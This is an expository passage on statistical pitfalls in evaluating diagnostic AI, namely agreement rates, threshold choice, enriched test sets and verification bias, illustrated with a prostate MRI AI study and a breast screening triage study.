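The main result of the prostate study was how often the AI and radiologists agreed with the diagnosis from standard care. In PRIME, the AI agreed for 83% of men and radiologists for 67.4%. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, the figures were 87.7% and 72.8%. This agreement rate is the same measure as accuracy, so it has the same weakness. Calling every man healthy would agree with the diagnosis for about 70% of men in PRIME and 96% in IP1-PROSTAGRAM.

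Saha and colleagues planned to call the AI interchangeable with radiologists if the lower confidence limit for its agreement was no more than five percentage points below the radiologists' estimated agreement. Given the prevalences in the protocol, a rule that calls everyone healthy would pass this test in all three groups. The AUROCs show that PI-CAI-2B does far better than such a rule, but passing the agreement test could not have shown this.

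The comparison also mixes skill with the choice of threshold. The protocol estimates the radiologists' agreement from an earlier study, in which 62 radiologists read 400 scans, and adjusts it to each group's prevalence. For PRIME it uses a cautious cutoff, at which radiologists agreed with the diagnosis in 89.5% of men with cancer but only 58.1% of men without it. The AI uses the threshold that maximises Youden's index.

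Simulations in the protocol show how much the choice of threshold matters at a prevalence of 30%. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.75 agreed with the diagnosis in 70.0% of cases at the Youden threshold, about the same as the 69.9% for a classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 whose threshold matched the radiologists' specificity. Much of the AI's lead of nearly 16 points in PRIME could therefore come from the threshold. Saha and colleagues advise against using the Youden threshold in practice and want each centre to set its own threshold based on its patients, purpose and capacity for follow-up.

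### Enriched test sets

An enriched test set contains a larger share of diseased patients than the clinic would see. Enrichment is a sensible way to estimate sensitivity without asking radiologists to read thousands of normal scans. Of the 400 scans in the earlier reader study, 133 (33%) showed significant cancer, compared with 2,440 of 10,207 (24%) in the full collection described by Saha, Bjartell and Huisman. In a screening programme, the share can be 4%.

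It is a mistake to read the results as if the study's artificial prevalence were real. At the cautious cutoff, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 57.7%, which gives a PPV of 51% among the 400 scans but only 8% at a prevalence of 4%. Accuracy, F1, MCC, the AUPRC, net benefit and calibration also depend on prevalence. Raising the prevalence from 4% to 33% multiplies the odds of disease by 12, so a model with correct probabilities for screening would appear to severely underestimate risk.

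Reweighting the results to the true prevalence, as Saha and colleagues do for the radiologists, corrects this arithmetic but can't remove the spectrum effect. The healthy men in the reader study had come to specialist hospitals because a doctor suspected cancer, and many probably had benign changes that look like cancer. Men who accept an invitation to screening may have fewer of these changes, so the radiologists' specificity could be higher in screening.

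### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when the test result affects who gets the reference standard. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. Doctors biopsy all 170 patients who test positive but only a random tenth of the 830 who test negative. That leaves 747 patients without a confirmed diagnosis.

| Treatment of the 747 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
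|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perform the missing biopsies | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.976 |
| Leave them out | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.976 |
| Assume they are healthy | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.998 |

Either shortcut hides most of the missed cases. Leaving the patients out also removes most of the true negatives, which makes specificity look far worse than it is. The predictive values stay correct because the verified patients in each row of the confusion matrix are still representative of that row. Researchers could recover the correct figures by counting each verified patient with a negative test ten times, but only because the doctors chose those patients at random. In practice, doctors are more likely to order a biopsy for patients who worry them despite a negative test.

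The ADNEX validation included only women who had surgery. This has a similar effect to leaving out unverified patients, because doctors operate less often on masses that look benign.

In the prostate study, 33% of men in PRIME, 67% in STHLM3-MRI and 59% in IP1-PROSTAGRAM had no biopsy or follow-up to confirm a negative scan. To calculate the AUROCs, Saha and colleagues planned to impute these men's diagnoses 100 times, starting from a 3% chance of cancer and adjusting it for age and blood test results. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, a 3% chance would add about seven cancers among the 229 unverified men to the roughly 16 known ones. If the radiologists had flagged all 16, their sensitivity would be 100% without the imputed cancers and about 70% with them. Starting from a 1% chance would instead give about 87%. When a disease is rare, the estimated sensitivity can depend more on the assumed starting chance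 than on the scans.

Saha and colleagues chose agreement as their main result because it let them include the unverified men. For those men, the diagnosis came from at least two expert radiologists reading the same MRI scan that the AI analysed. A cancer that the radiologists missed therefore counts as an error if the AI detects it and as a correct result if the AI misses it too. On the PROBAST+AI questions, this reference standard would raise concerns because it differs between patients and uses the predictor data.

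Following patients over time can reveal some of the missed cases. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 examinations from Norway's screening programme. The AI had an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting both interval cancers and those radiologists found at screening. Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, after a negative result, so counting them reveals cancers that the radiologists missed.

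The proposed use of the AI is to send only high-risk scans to radiologists, which could reduce their reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The 2.7% excludes interval cancers, some of which the AI might have caught earlier. The absolute number of cancers missed depends on the programme. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, a loss of 2.7% is about 16 cancers in every 100,000 examinations.
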